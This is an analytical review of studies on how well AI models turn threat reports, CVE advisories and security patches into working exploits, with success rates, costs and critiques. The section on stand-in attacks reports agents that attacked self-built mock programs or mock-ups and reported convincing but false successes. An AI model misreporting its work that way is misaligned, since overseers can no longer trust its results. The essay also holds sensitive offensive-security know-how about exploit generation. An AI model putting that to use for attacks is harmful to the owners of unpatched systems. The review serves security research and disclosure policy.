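In 2025, the security company Trend Micro tested whether a model could recreate malware from one of the company's own threat reports. Flores, Huq and colleagues used Claude Opus 4 and a coding tool to reproduce parts of the software used by the espionage group Earth Alux, as they describe in *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?* "Vibe coding" means writing software by describing to a model what it should do.

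The model planned the work and wrote code that imitated the group's backdoor, including how it communicated and stayed installed. The first version was in Python, and the team then had it rewritten in C. The code resembled the original in the respects the report described, but it was unfinished, and Flores and colleagues concluded that completing it would take technical skill. They also called it trivial to avoid safeguards by using uncensored models that anyone can download. heise online's *Vibe malware* describes the whole experiment as using such models, so it isn't clear how much of the code came from Claude.

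Flores and colleagues describe a single demonstration and give no success rate or measure of how much work remained. They did not have a programmer attempt the same task without AI, or ask the model for similar malware without showing it the report, so the experiment cannot show whether AI or the report helped. Backdoors are a familiar kind of program, and a model might have written an equally useful one from a general description.

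The report certainly contributed the resemblance to Earth Alux, which is useful to attackers who want to mislead investigators. Investigators often identify a group by its tools and habits, so someone who can copy those from a public report can make an attack look like that group's work. heise online concluded that the method would appeal more to groups with this aim than to newcomers. Flores and colleagues think that such copies would fool only investigators who rely on matching technical traces, and recommend also looking at an attacker's aims and choice of victims.

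Trend Micro's researchers still want companies to keep publishing, but to consider how attackers could use models to misuse the details. Defenders depend on the reports, and attackers were reading them long before AI could help. Leaked internal messages from the ransomware gang Conti include discussions of such posts. These arguments are sensible, but the experiment doesn't test whether they outweigh the risk, and Trend Micro has an interest in the answer because it publishes threat reports and sells protection.

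*Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for a system that does adversary emulation, in which defenders replay a known group's methods on a test network to see what they would detect. The system took 11 reports from South Korea's internet security agency, averaging about 41 pages, and turned each into a series of steps that a standard testing platform could carry out.

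Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall among four models. With it, a series had about 27 steps, of which about 70 percent ran at the first attempt and 84 percent ran after up to three rounds of corrections. The steps covered 52 percent of the techniques in the reports. For all 11 reports, the system carried out a step matching the attackers' final goal, which was usually to send data out of the network. Preparing a series cost $0.35 in model fees and took a little over three minutes.

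That is a strong result for the price, but the conditions were favourable. The Korean reports are unusually detailed and include commands and file paths from real intrusions. Choi and colleagues tried ten reports from an older collection, where reports are on average less than a fifth as long. Only 65 percent of the steps from those reports ran, and a combined score for how well the techniques matched the report fell from about 60 to 31 percent. In the main experiment, antivirus software was off and the three machines lacked the latest security updates. The model also had a document from the network's operator that listed addresses, software versions and user accounts. A real intruder would have to find out most of that without being detected.

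The operator's document was necessary because descriptions of past attacks give little detail about the systems on which they worked. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) measured this in *AutoSUT* using ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attackers' methods. They found no version number or standard product identifier in 97.6 percent of its software entries, and a CVE number for only 9.6 percent of the recorded campaigns. They then built several different test systems that all fitted the catalogue's description of the same campaign. Full prose reports can be more specific than the catalogue, as the Korean ones are. But an attacker needs these details about the next victim's network, so even a perfect description of the last victim's would be of limited use.

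## How much published detail does a model need?

Researchers can control what a model reads more closely with catalogued flaws than with papers or threat reports. They can start with a short description, add the patch and then the source code, and measure how the success rate changes. Success rates in tests on known flaws range from 5 to 87 percent. The amount of text explains only part of that range, because the tests also differ in what the model has to build and what counts as success.

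### GPT-4 and 15 known flaws

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten language models on 15 known flaws in open-source software, most of them in web applications. The researchers rebuilt the vulnerable versions on their own machines and ran each model as an agent with a terminal, a browser and web search. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87 percent) when it had the CVE description and one (7 percent) when it didn't. The other nine models exploited none.

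The 87 percent is the share of flaws that were exploited in at least one of five attempts. Single attempts worked 40 percent of the time and cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per working exploit. The 87 percent is a fair measure for an attacker who can try as often as they like on a practice copy of the target, but 40 percent is closer for one who has to succeed the first time.

Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases but could exploit only one of them. The description may therefore have helped the agent do more than locate the flaw.

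In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) suggested that an agent with web search could have fetched existing exploits. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long, and the US National Vulnerability Database linked to them. In his view, the experiment showed a clever scanner and crawler but gave no evidence that GPT-4 could develop exploits. When he gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits supply.

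Fang and colleagues had pointed out that 11 of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that the model exploited 9 of them. It therefore probably hadn't memorised the exploits, but this doesn't answer Rohlf's objection, because an agent that can search the web could look them up instead.

Rohlf can't show that the agent copied the exploits, either. The team released neither its prompts nor the model's outputs, and he describes testing only one flaw himself. He found no public exploit for four of the flaws, so by his count at least two of GPT-4's 13 successes must have come from some other source, perhaps a detailed advisory.

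He is right about what the experiment measured, though. Removing the description also removed the agent's means of looking up anything else about the flaw. The gap between 87 and 7 percent is therefore closer to the effect of everything published about a flaw than to the effect of a few sentences in a catalogue. His objection is weaker against the idea that such an agent helps attackers, because getting a published PoC to run takes real work, as the specialists in Dang and colleagues' study found.

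### Adding the patch and the code

Zhao and colleagues avoided the web-search problem by putting the published material directly into the prompt, one layer at a time. They tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on 100 flaws in web applications. They counted a flaw only if all three attempts produced a working PoC, which people confirmed by running it.

Given only the description, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each succeeded with 8 percent of the flaws. Adding the patch raised this to 13 percent for GPT-4o and 20 percent for DeepSeek-R1. With the full text of the files the patch changed, the figures were 21 and 34 percent, respectively.

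The descriptions that were enough were unusually informative. Three explained how to exploit the flaw, and five clearly identified its cause, such as the vulnerable component and parameter, in code with no further protection. A typical CVE entry for the document server would probably not have been enough for these models, but one that also named the function and the part of the request it fails to check might have been.

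More than 80 percent of the failures occurred because the published material didn't show how a request from outside reaches the faulty code. When the researchers traced that route by hand and gave the models the relevant functions, success rose to 38 percent for GPT-4o and 54 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Providing whole files instead of selected functions lowered success by 9 to 13 percentage points, so extra text can also hurt performance. When the researchers also added worked examples, step-by-step guidance and feedback from failed attempts, success reached 68 percent for GPT-4o and 72 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

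The last two gains came from having someone pick out the right code and test the models' attempts, not from more publishing. The software was open source, so the code was already public. Model fees for the whole study came to about $40, while people spent more than 120 hours checking the PoCs, in addition to building the test systems. An agent that can search a codebase and run programs does some of the selection and testing itself, so it should depend less on what an advisory includes.

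*CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, a Cisco study by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), divided the published material more finely, into six levels. The first gives a model only the description, and the second adds the CVE number. The third adds the record from the National Vulnerability Database, which includes facts such as the type of flaw and the affected versions. The fourth replaces that record with GitHub's security advisory, the fifth includes both, and the sixth adds related material from GitHub. Across 17 models, scores rose substantially from the second level to the third and then plateaued.

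Nobody ran these exploits, so the scores don't show whether working exploits would follow the same pattern. If they did, a vendor would gain little by keeping its advisory vague once the basic facts were in the database. GPT-5.2 compared each exploit with a published one and awarded up to 26 points, of which only 5 were for aiming at the right flaw in the right way. Some of the others were for good documentation or safeguards against accidental damage, which an attacker doesn't need. The scores also depended on whether a model attempted the task. On flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, o3 averaged 17 points and the newer GPT-5 only 4. More than half of GPT-5's points came from the one criterion on which an answer without an exploit could score, so it was probably avoiding the task more than failing at it.

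The study also suggests that simple flaws require less capability from the model. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, averaged 13.5 points on path traversal (the flaw in the document server) and 6.6 on remote code execution. Chen and colleagues suspect that path traversal relies more on familiar patterns that a model can memorise.

### The same description, a better model

*CyberGym* (2025) has four information levels, and even the lowest includes the source code of the vulnerable program. Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, level 2 the record of a crash it caused, and level 3 the fix. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the fixed one. This isn't trivial even with the code, since automated testing tools take a median of 324 days to find a flaw in such projects.

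Most published CyberGym scores are for level 1. When the benchmark launched in June 2025, the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 17.9 percent on 1,507 tasks, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent. The descriptions had not changed in those ten months, so the improvement must have come from the models and the agent software around them. The amount of detail a model needs is therefore not fixed, and an advisory that was vague enough to be safe in 2025 may not have been safe a year later.

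However, CyberGym's descriptions usually give the flaw's approximate location, type and cause, which is more than the CVE rules require. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) calls level 1 the most realistic of the four levels because it resembles the position of a developer who has the code and a bug report. For an attacker who wants to use an N-day in open-source software, level 3 is at least as realistic, because the fix is public too. Measuring how much the description contributes would require comparing level 1 with level 0, where the agent has the code but no description.

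Levels in other benchmarks can mean something different. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) borrows the idea of levels from CyberGym, but its levels for websites describe the target. At the lowest level the agent gets only an address, at the next it also learns which pages are vulnerable, and at the highest it also learns what type of flaw each page has. An advisory about a product might give the type of flaw, but it wouldn't tell an attacker which pages on a particular company's site to try.

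### Why one system reached 51 percent and another test found 5

Two more studies seem to contradict each other. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) presents CVE-Genie, which starts from a CVE entry, collects the linked pages and source code, rebuilds the vulnerable software and writes an exploit. It reproduced 428 of 841 flaws (51 percent) at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. In *ReproBench*, agents started from a CVE number and succeeded with 8 of 150 combinations of flaw and model (5.3 percent), even though the models were newer and each combination got three tries.

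| Study | What the model got | What counted as success | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | CVE description and web search | Working exploit in one of five tries | GPT-4 (2023) | 87% |
| Fang and colleagues | Web search, no description | Same | GPT-4 (2023) | 7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Description | Working PoC in all three tries | GPT-4o (May 2024), DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 8%, 8% |
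| Zhao and colleagues | Description and patch | Same | Same | 13%, 20% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Description, patch and affected files | Same | Same | 21%, 34% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Description, patch, hand-picked code, guidance and feedback | Same | Same | 68%, 72% |
| Chen and colleagues | Six levels of public information | Points from a model judge, exploits not run | 17 models (2024–2026) | Scores level off after the third level |
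| *CyberGym*, level 1 | Description and source code | Input that crashes only the unfixed version | Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 17.9% |
| *CyberGym*, level 1 | Same | Same | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 83.1% |
| Ullah and colleagues | CVE entry, linked pages and source code | Exploit that passes automated checks, up to three runs | o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | 51% |
| *ReproBench* | CVE number and internet access | Flaw triggered in the real device software in one of three tries | Five models (2026) | 5.3% |

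The missing text probably doesn't explain ReproBench's low figure. A CVE number doesn't describe the flaw, but the agents could look it up, and they scored an average of 13.9 out of 15 points for gathering information. The benchmark's designers also deliberately chose flaws with plenty of public documentation.

The agent struggled with the steps that followed. All 30 flaws were in the built-in software of devices such as routers and cameras, for which an agent usually has no source code. The agent had to find the right version of that software, unpack it and get it running on a computer that lacked the device's hardware. The average score for that last step was 3.7 out of 20. Six of the 16 successful runs involved a router with the same type of processor as the test machine, so the agent didn't need to emulate it. An attacker who bought the router could avoid much of this difficulty.

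CVE-Genie worked on open-source software, some of which installs with a single command, but setting up the software stopped it about as often as writing the exploit did. In a trial with 60 flaws, the best model set up the vulnerable software for 32. The system then produced valid exploits for 16 of these and a sound automatic check for 15. In the full test, it reproduced 73 percent of the flaws in software libraries and 18 percent of those in desktop programs. It reproduced none of the flaws in one web project whose installation guide was on another website that the agents couldn't open.

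Ullah and colleagues also tested CVE-Genie with missing information, using 15 flaws that it could reliably reproduce with the full record. It reproduced 11 without the advisory and any PoC in it, 10 without the patch, and 9 (60 percent) from the description alone. That is far above the 8 percent that Zhao and colleagues found for descriptions, but the comparison is unfair because CVE-Genie still had the source code and could run its attempts, and the researchers had picked flaws that they knew it could handle.

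In one of these cases, the system made up for the missing advisory by reading the fix. The developers had added a test to catch the flaw if it returned, and the test closely resembled the PoC that the researchers had removed. Publishing such a test largely defeats the purpose of withholding the PoC. With only the description, the system failed on its first run and succeeded on its second, at a total cost of $4.50, compared with $0.67 when it had the fix.

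The larger test gives inconsistent results on how much a public PoC helps. For the 25 most common types of flaw, the figures imply a success rate of about 56 percent with a PoC and 43 percent without one. For path traversal, the system reproduced 11 of 22 flaws with a PoC and 5 of 15 without. But the paper also reports that 231 of the 428 reproduced flaws had no PoC. Since only about half of all 841 flaws lacked one, this would mean that success was slightly more likely without a PoC, which is hard to reconcile with the breakdown by type.

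### Agents that attack a stand-in

In 204 of ReproBench's 450 runs (45.3 percent), the agent wrote a small program with the same kind of flaw as the real software, attacked that program instead and reported the result. These reports often looked convincing, with a genuine crash and a plausible exploit. For one router, the agent assumed in 14 of 15 runs that the manufacturer's software was unavailable and built a stand-in. In the remaining run, it checked and found that anyone could download the software.

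ReproBench gave no credit for these stand-ins in its last two stages, but a benchmark that relied on the agents' own reports might have counted many of them as successes. Ullah and colleagues also saw models build a mock-up of the project when installation failed, and sometimes install the newest version, which no longer had the flaw. CVE-Genie therefore has other models review each stage. In a test without these reviewers, it reproduced 8 of 15 flaws instead of all 15, and false reproductions rose by 47 percent. The reviewers also make mistakes, so some of the 428 successes may be false, although the researchers checked 50 by hand.

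Success is harder to fake in CyberGym because its own server runs the agent's input on both versions of the program, but the input only has to cause a crash. In *ExploitGym*, agents already have the triggering input and must build a working exploit. With safeguards off, Claude Mythos Preview completed 157 of 898 tasks (17 percent) and GPT-5.5 completed 120 (13 percent). Mythos Preview scored far lower here than the 83 percent it scored in CyberGym, despite having more information, because the goal was harder. The two sets of tasks differ, so one can't calculate from these scores how many crashes would become exploits.

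False successes also affect how much an attacker would gain. A specialist would soon notice that an agent had attacked its own mock-up, but a novice might find out only when the exploit did nothing to the real target, and would then need to know enough to ask for a better one.

### Has the model seen the answer?

Many of these flaws have been public for years, along with their fixes and sometimes their exploits, so a model may be reproducing an answer from its training data instead of working it out. All 841 flaws in CVE-Genie's main test became public after the models' training data ended, as did most of those in Fang and colleagues' study. Testing on newer flaws doesn't stop an agent from reading an answer during the test, though, and CVE-Genie reads the linked advisories, about half of which contain a PoC.

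Zhao and colleagues used flaws from 2017 to 2024, which the models may have seen in training, so they also tested the models with only the CVE numbers. The resulting PoCs didn't match the real flaws. This suggests that the models weren't relying on memory but doesn't rule it out, because a detailed description could trigger recall that a bare number doesn't.

For CyberGym, the problem may grow over time. Its tasks are historical flaws in public projects, and each new generation of models has had more chance to train on the fixes and on discussions of the benchmark itself. This may explain some of the rise from 17.9 to 83.1 percent, but it is probably not the main reason, since the newest models also find flaws that nobody has written about. Chen and colleagues note that Claude Mythos Preview has discovered thousands of vulnerabilities. For a model that can do that, a published description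 may mainly save time rather than supply a missing idea.

Whether it matters that a model recalled an exploit from its training data instead of working it out depends on what the result is used for. An attacker using a three-year-old flaw to break into a server benefits equally either way. Someone deciding whether to publish a new advisory needs to know what models can do with text that was not in their training data, so only results on new flaws are relevant to that decision.

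### Ten minutes after a proposed fix

A case from August 2026 suggests that people can act on a newly published text very quickly, which laboratory tests can't show. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy found that someone had probed his server within about ten minutes of a fix being proposed. In his own test, a model needed only a vague description of the flaw.

If the probe was a response to the proposal, this one case is enough to show that attackers can start looking for vulnerable servers before a fix is ready to install, and coordinated disclosure has to allow for that. The test also shows that a vague description was enough for at least one flaw.

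The timing alone doesn't prove that the prober had read the proposal or used AI. Automated scanners contact public servers all the time, so one could turn up in any ten-minute period by chance. Coincidence is much less likely if the request matched this particular flaw, but a person could still have sent it with a conventional script, and a probe alone doesn't mean that anyone broke in.

Madhavapeddy already knew about the flaw when he ran his own test, so he could recognise a correct answer immediately, and his wording may have guided the model towards it. One success is also not enough to estimate a success rate. The case doesn't show how common such probes are either, because people whose servers receive none after a proposed fix have no reason to write about it. To estimate that, someone would have to record matching requests on many servers before and after a large number of proposed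 fixes.

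## How quickly and cheaply can models turn security patches into exploits?

A vendor can keep its advisory vague or withhold a proof-of-concept exploit, but it has to release the patch so users can fix their systems. If a model can turn the difference between the old and new versions into an exploit within hours, attackers have time to use it against users who take days or weeks to update.

### Why a patch reveals the flaw

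Programmers tend to fix a flaw with the smallest change that works, often a new check like the one in the document server. An input that fails the new check is probably one the old version mishandled. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, built a tool on this idea. In their running example, a program adds 2 or 3 to a number the user supplies and sets aside that much memory. If the number is close to the largest one the program can represent, the sum wraps around to almost zero and the program sets aside far too little. Only three of about 4.3 billion possible inputs cause this, so random testing would rarely find one. The patch adds a check that the sum is larger than the original number, and a reader can use that check to work out exactly which inputs cause the problem.

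Commercial software usually reaches users as a binary, a file of machine instructions without the names and comments that make source code readable. Specialists had tools for comparing binaries well before 2008, but rebuilding a program rearranges much of its machine code, and it took experience to separate the fix from irrelevant differences. The security company Errata Security described the remaining steps in its reply to Brumley and colleagues' *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008). The analyst had to work out which inputs triggered the flaw, find a way to get one of them to the faulty code, and then build the exploit. About half the time, gaining control of the program was very hard and could take several days.

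Brumley and colleagues' tool produced exploits for five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes and once in under 30 seconds. However, they counted as an exploit any input that made the program behave unsafely, even if it only caused a crash. If the flaw was in a shared library, the tool's output could be a set of values for one function, which an attacker can't simply send to a victim. Errata Security objected that the tool automated only the quickest step.

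The paper's warning remains more relevant than its tool. Brumley and colleagues argued that whoever received a patch first could attack the machines that didn't have it yet. At the time, it took about 24 hours for 80 percent of the machines using Windows Update to check for a new patch.

### How long people took

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of patches, starts from the view that turning a patch into an exploit used to take weeks. Two of its main examples don't support this view well. One is WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017, which appeared 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. Its makers used an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency, so the 59 days don't measure how long it takes to analyse a patch.

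The other example is *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), an analysis by the security company Mandiant. According to Xiao and colleagues, 16 of its 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit, but the original appears to show that about 16 took less than a month and about nine took longer. It examined 60 flaws, of which attackers first exploited 42 percent (about 25) after a patch was available. They exploited 12 percent of the 60 within a week of the patch and another 15 percent within a month, which is about 16 flaws in total.

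Public exploits often appeared quickly too. Unit 42's *State of Exploit Development* matched 11,079 exploits from a public archive to CVE entries and found that 23 percent had appeared within a week of the patch and 50 percent within a month. For a major new flaw, Errata Security thought somebody probably had a working exploit within 24 hours. It analysed patches itself a couple of times a month, and its author had earlier used patch analysis to write detection rules for a flaw whose finders refused to publish details.

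Specialists could therefore be fast when a flaw was worth the effort. But these figures cover only flaws that somebody exploited, and there were probably many patches that no specialist bothered to analyse. A model might not be much faster than the best specialists on a famous flaw, but it could analyse every patch as closely as specialists used to analyse a few.

### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

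Xiao and colleagues first tested six Claude models on 18 fixes to SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript in web pages. For each fix, the models received the source code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and builds of SpiderMonkey from before and after the fix, which were set up to report memory errors. The models had no internet access and didn't see the advisory, the finder's test case or anything else from Mozilla's restricted bug report.

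The researchers also removed the test that Mozilla's programmers had written for the fix. Ullah and colleagues found that such a test can closely resemble a PoC, so removing it may have made the task harder than it is for some attackers.

As in *CyberGym*, the model's file had to crash the old build but not the fixed one. To count as an exploit, the file had to read a random secret that JavaScript can't normally reach, again only on the old build. Each model had three tries at each flaw.

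Opus 4.5 produced crashes for 2 of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Claude Mythos Preview for 14. Mythos Preview then built exploits for 8 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 2, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for 1 each. Mythos Preview built its first exploit in just under an hour and had all eight after roughly 12 hours.

The models differed less in speed on the easiest flaws. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation* reports that Mythos Preview needed 12 minutes for its first crash and Opus 4.8 needed 8. But Mythos Preview was far more reliable in a separate test with 50 tries per flaw. It produced the crash every time for 7 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

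The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, each of which lets someone who can already run programs on a machine take full control of it. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models received the old and new binaries, a comparison of the two versions, an automatic reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's advisory and public list of function names. They worked with an ordinary user's rights on a virtual machine running the vulnerable version of Windows. The researchers checked results by recompiling the model's code and running it on a fresh machine, and another model looked for cheating.

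Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws for about $2,200 in model fees, or $122 per crash. It gained full control through 8 of them for $15,700, or just under $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 triggered 15 flaws, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 triggered 13 each, but none of the three completed an exploit. Opus 4.8 came close several times, building most of the pieces but failing to combine them.

Microsoft had rated exploitation as "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one flaw rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may need to change its ratings, which it bases on what human researchers can do. But most of their evidence consists of crashes, while the ratings are about exploits.

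News reports differ on how long the Windows exploits took. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* gives 5.7 hours for the slowest, while SecurityWeek gives 18 hours for all eight. All the times in the study are also somewhat low, because each is the fastest of three tries at a flaw. An attacker who made one attempt after another would wait longer.

### Results from other teams

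No government institute appears to have repeated these tests. AISI, for example, measures how well models do on self-contained hacking tasks, whose difficulty it grades by how long an expert would need to complete them. But several university teams have run their own experiments on patches, some with newer models.

In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (February 2026) gave GPT-5.1 Codex Max the patches for 100 Linux kernel flaws that people had already exploited for a Google reward programme. They asked the model only to trigger the flaws, not to write exploits, and it triggered 56 in a single run. Attempts, including failed ones, cost about $4 and took 19 minutes on average.

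*CyberBinGym*, from November, is closer to the Windows test, but it gives agents only the old and new binaries, with no advisory or function names. GPT-5.6 triggered 88 of 100 flaws and exploited 20 programs. Claude Opus 5 triggered 85 and exploited 6, and Kimi K3 triggered 64 and exploited none. GPT-5.6 cost $28 per task, or about $141 per successful exploit.

The price was low partly because the programs lacked some common protections against memory attacks. When the researchers rebuilt the 20 exploited programs with those protections, GPT-5.6 exploited only two. Some of that drop is probably due to chance, because the figures imply that in a repeat test without the added protections, the model succeeded in only 7 of 15 runs on programs it could exploit at all.

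In the benchmark, GPT-5.6 triggered more flaws when it had the patched binary as well as the old one. On 20 tasks, it triggered 18 flaws with both binaries and 11 with only the old one. The number of exploits also rose from 2 to 5, but that could easily be chance. In a comparison on 50 tasks, adding a description of the flaw gave GPT-5.6 no clear benefit. If this holds more widely, keeping an advisory vague offers very little protection once the patch is out.

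In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) tested whether public Linux patches can lead to exploits for Android phones, whose kernel derives from Linux. They started with 10,301 CVE entries published over 33 months. Automated screening left 152 flaws that seemed to affect Android and be reachable from an ordinary app. GPT-5.6 Sol triggered 38 of them from such an app and built verified exploits for 17, with Android's normal defences switched on.

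A successful exploit took a median of 14.3 hours and $321. Including screening and all failed attempts, the cost per exploit was $1,692, close to the figure for Windows. Most failed exploit attempts hit a spending limit of $1,250, so a larger budget would probably have produced more exploits. Ten of the 17 flaws had no published exploit when the experiments began, so the model is less likely to have relied on memory.

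| Study | Material | Model | Flaws triggered | Exploits | Model fees per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | Linux kernel source code | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 56 of 100 | Not tested | – |
| Xiao and colleagues | Source code of Firefox's JavaScript engine | Claude Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 of 18 | – |
| Xiao and colleagues | Windows kernel binaries | Claude Mythos Preview | 18 of 21 | 8 of 21 | About $2,000 |
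| *CyberBinGym* | Binaries from 53 open-source projects | GPT-5.6 | 88 of 100 | 20 of 100 | About $141 |
| Shehada and Qian | Linux patches, tested on Android | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38 of 152 | 17 of 152 | $1,692 |

Less detail is available on the newest models. In May 2026, *ExploitBench* gave public models known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine along with the patches. The models regularly caused crashes but didn't reliably build exploits. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100 percent on that benchmark, according to Penligent's *GPT-6 Astra Zero-Day*.

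Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a broader test on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol but did not solve most of the medium and hard challenges. Some of those challenges require finding a new flaw, which may be harder than working from a patch.

### Hours to exploit, days to update

Xiao and colleagues compare their results with two kinds of patch gap. For the flaws in the study, Firefox fixes appeared in Mozilla's public source code a median of 19 days before the release that included them, and ordinary users couldn't install them during that time. A Windows update is available to everyone at once, but Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service for managed devices, typically takes 7 days to offer it to 90 percent of an organisation's devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

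At the measured speeds, an attacker would have had all eight Firefox exploits more than 18 days before a typical release. The eight Windows exploits would have been ready about six days before the update reached 90 percent of devices, even if SecurityWeek's longer time is right. Xiao and colleagues write that the exploits would have existed before any devices received the patch. The 7-day figure doesn't establish that, since the first devices could receive the patch much earlier than the rest.

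The Firefox comparison also leaves out the search for the right patch. The researchers gave the models known security fixes, while an attacker watching Mozilla's code has to pick these out from many ordinary changes. Mozilla keeps reports of fixed security bugs restricted until most users have updated (*Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3*, 2025), which makes the search harder.

This may not delay attackers for long. Shehada and Qian paid an average of $0.61 per patch to have a model judge whether the patch fixed a dangerous memory error. Linux received more than 200,000 changes in 33 months. After a free filter removed those irrelevant to Android, they estimate that having the model judge the rest would cost about $15,000.

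Fixes take much longer to reach Android phones than Firefox or Windows. Of the 17 exploited flaws in Shehada and Qian's study, eight were fixed on Google's Pixel phones during the study, a median of 181 days after the Linux patch. The other nine were still unfixed on the phones when the study ended. Only 3 of the 17 had appeared in Android's security bulletins. A human specialist would also have had time to write an exploit in six months, so the model's effect here is to increase the number of flaws an attacker can afford to try.

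Mozilla has been shortening the time between finishing a Firefox fix and shipping it. Firefox used to have a major release every four weeks, with one smaller update scheduled in between. In May, Meehan (2026) announced in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* that Mozilla could ship a smaller update in each of the other three weeks. One stated reason was that finished fixes were waiting weeks to ship. The announcement doesn't mention AI. Mozilla can still skip an update, and its criteria for including a fix early haven't changed, so some fixes may wait longer than a week.

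Brinkmann (2026) reported that Mozilla also planned to publish a major release every two weeks from September 2026, initially as an experiment. Google announced the same schedule for Chrome, according to TechSpot. Microsoft has also announced faster Windows security updates, according to it-daily, so the 7-day figure may already be out of date.

A week is still much longer than 12 hours, but a shorter gap leaves attackers less time for the other steps. *SoK* (2026) found no noticeable speedup in real attacks when it compared the time from disclosure to attack for each year from 2022 to mid-2026.

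### How much expertise an attacker still needs

Mythos Preview exploited fewer than half of the flaws in each of Xiao and colleagues' two tests, and the Firefox exploits alone took about 12 hours. These results don't quite support their conclusion that a lone operator can turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon "with no specialized expertise".

The claim about expertise is also untested, because no novices took part. The study measures what a model can do after security researchers have obtained matching versions of the software, set up the test machines, run the tools that reconstruct source code and written scripts that report how the kernel crashed. A novice might get stuck at any of these steps.

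However, this preparation requires more common skills than writing a kernel exploit does, and much of it can be reused for many patches. Shehada and Qian also had to design an elaborate system, but their instructions to the model contained no advice on exploitation. The two studies therefore support the narrower claim that a person who can set up such an environment may no longer need to know how to write the exploit.

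Anthropic ran its tests with safeguards off, and only selected organisations had access to Mythos Preview, so most attackers couldn't have repeated the results at the time. That is less reassuring now because Shehada and Qian used publicly available models, though an anonymous customer might not get the same help from them.

The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine alone. A complete browser runs code from web pages in a sandbox, a process with few permissions, and an attacker usually needs another flaw to escape it. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. The model found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit, but it didn't produce a complete attack on its own.

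The Windows exploits ran on a full operating system, but they are useful only to someone who already has access to the machine. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test finding targets, delivering an exploit or avoiding detection. A novice would still need help with all of these. A $2,000 exploit would be much more useful to a ransomware gang that already has access to company networks but has no one who can write kernel exploits.

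## How much do people gain from AI help in controlled trials?

Few trials have compared how well people carry out attacks with and without AI. In some, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, but in the newest one, people with AI scored more than twice as high as those without it.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial that Meta ran on 62 of its own employees. Half were specialists in attacking systems and half had other technical backgrounds. They all spent an hour on a practice challenge without AI, then an hour on a similar one with Llama 3 405B as a chatbot. With the model, the non-specialists completed 22 percent more phases of the attack and the specialists 6 percent fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Since everyone began without AI, an hour's practice may explain some of the non-specialists' gain. No participant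 finished a challenge, with or without the model.

### The RAND trial

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a larger, better-designed trial, which RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre and colleagues randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI, in groups of about equal size. Some were novices and others had technical backgrounds, some of them in security. The AI group used chatbots based on models such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4.1, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a series of tasks that make up a complete attack. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws.

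Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Most of the estimated effects of AI on chain completion were not statistically significant.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it improved their work at every stage. If motivation is part of the reason, an attacker who would once have given up after an hour might now continue, so they warn companies to expect more persistent attackers.

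Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either, and they're hard to interpret because they exclude everyone who failed. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish, they were probably slow, and including their times would understate how much AI helped.

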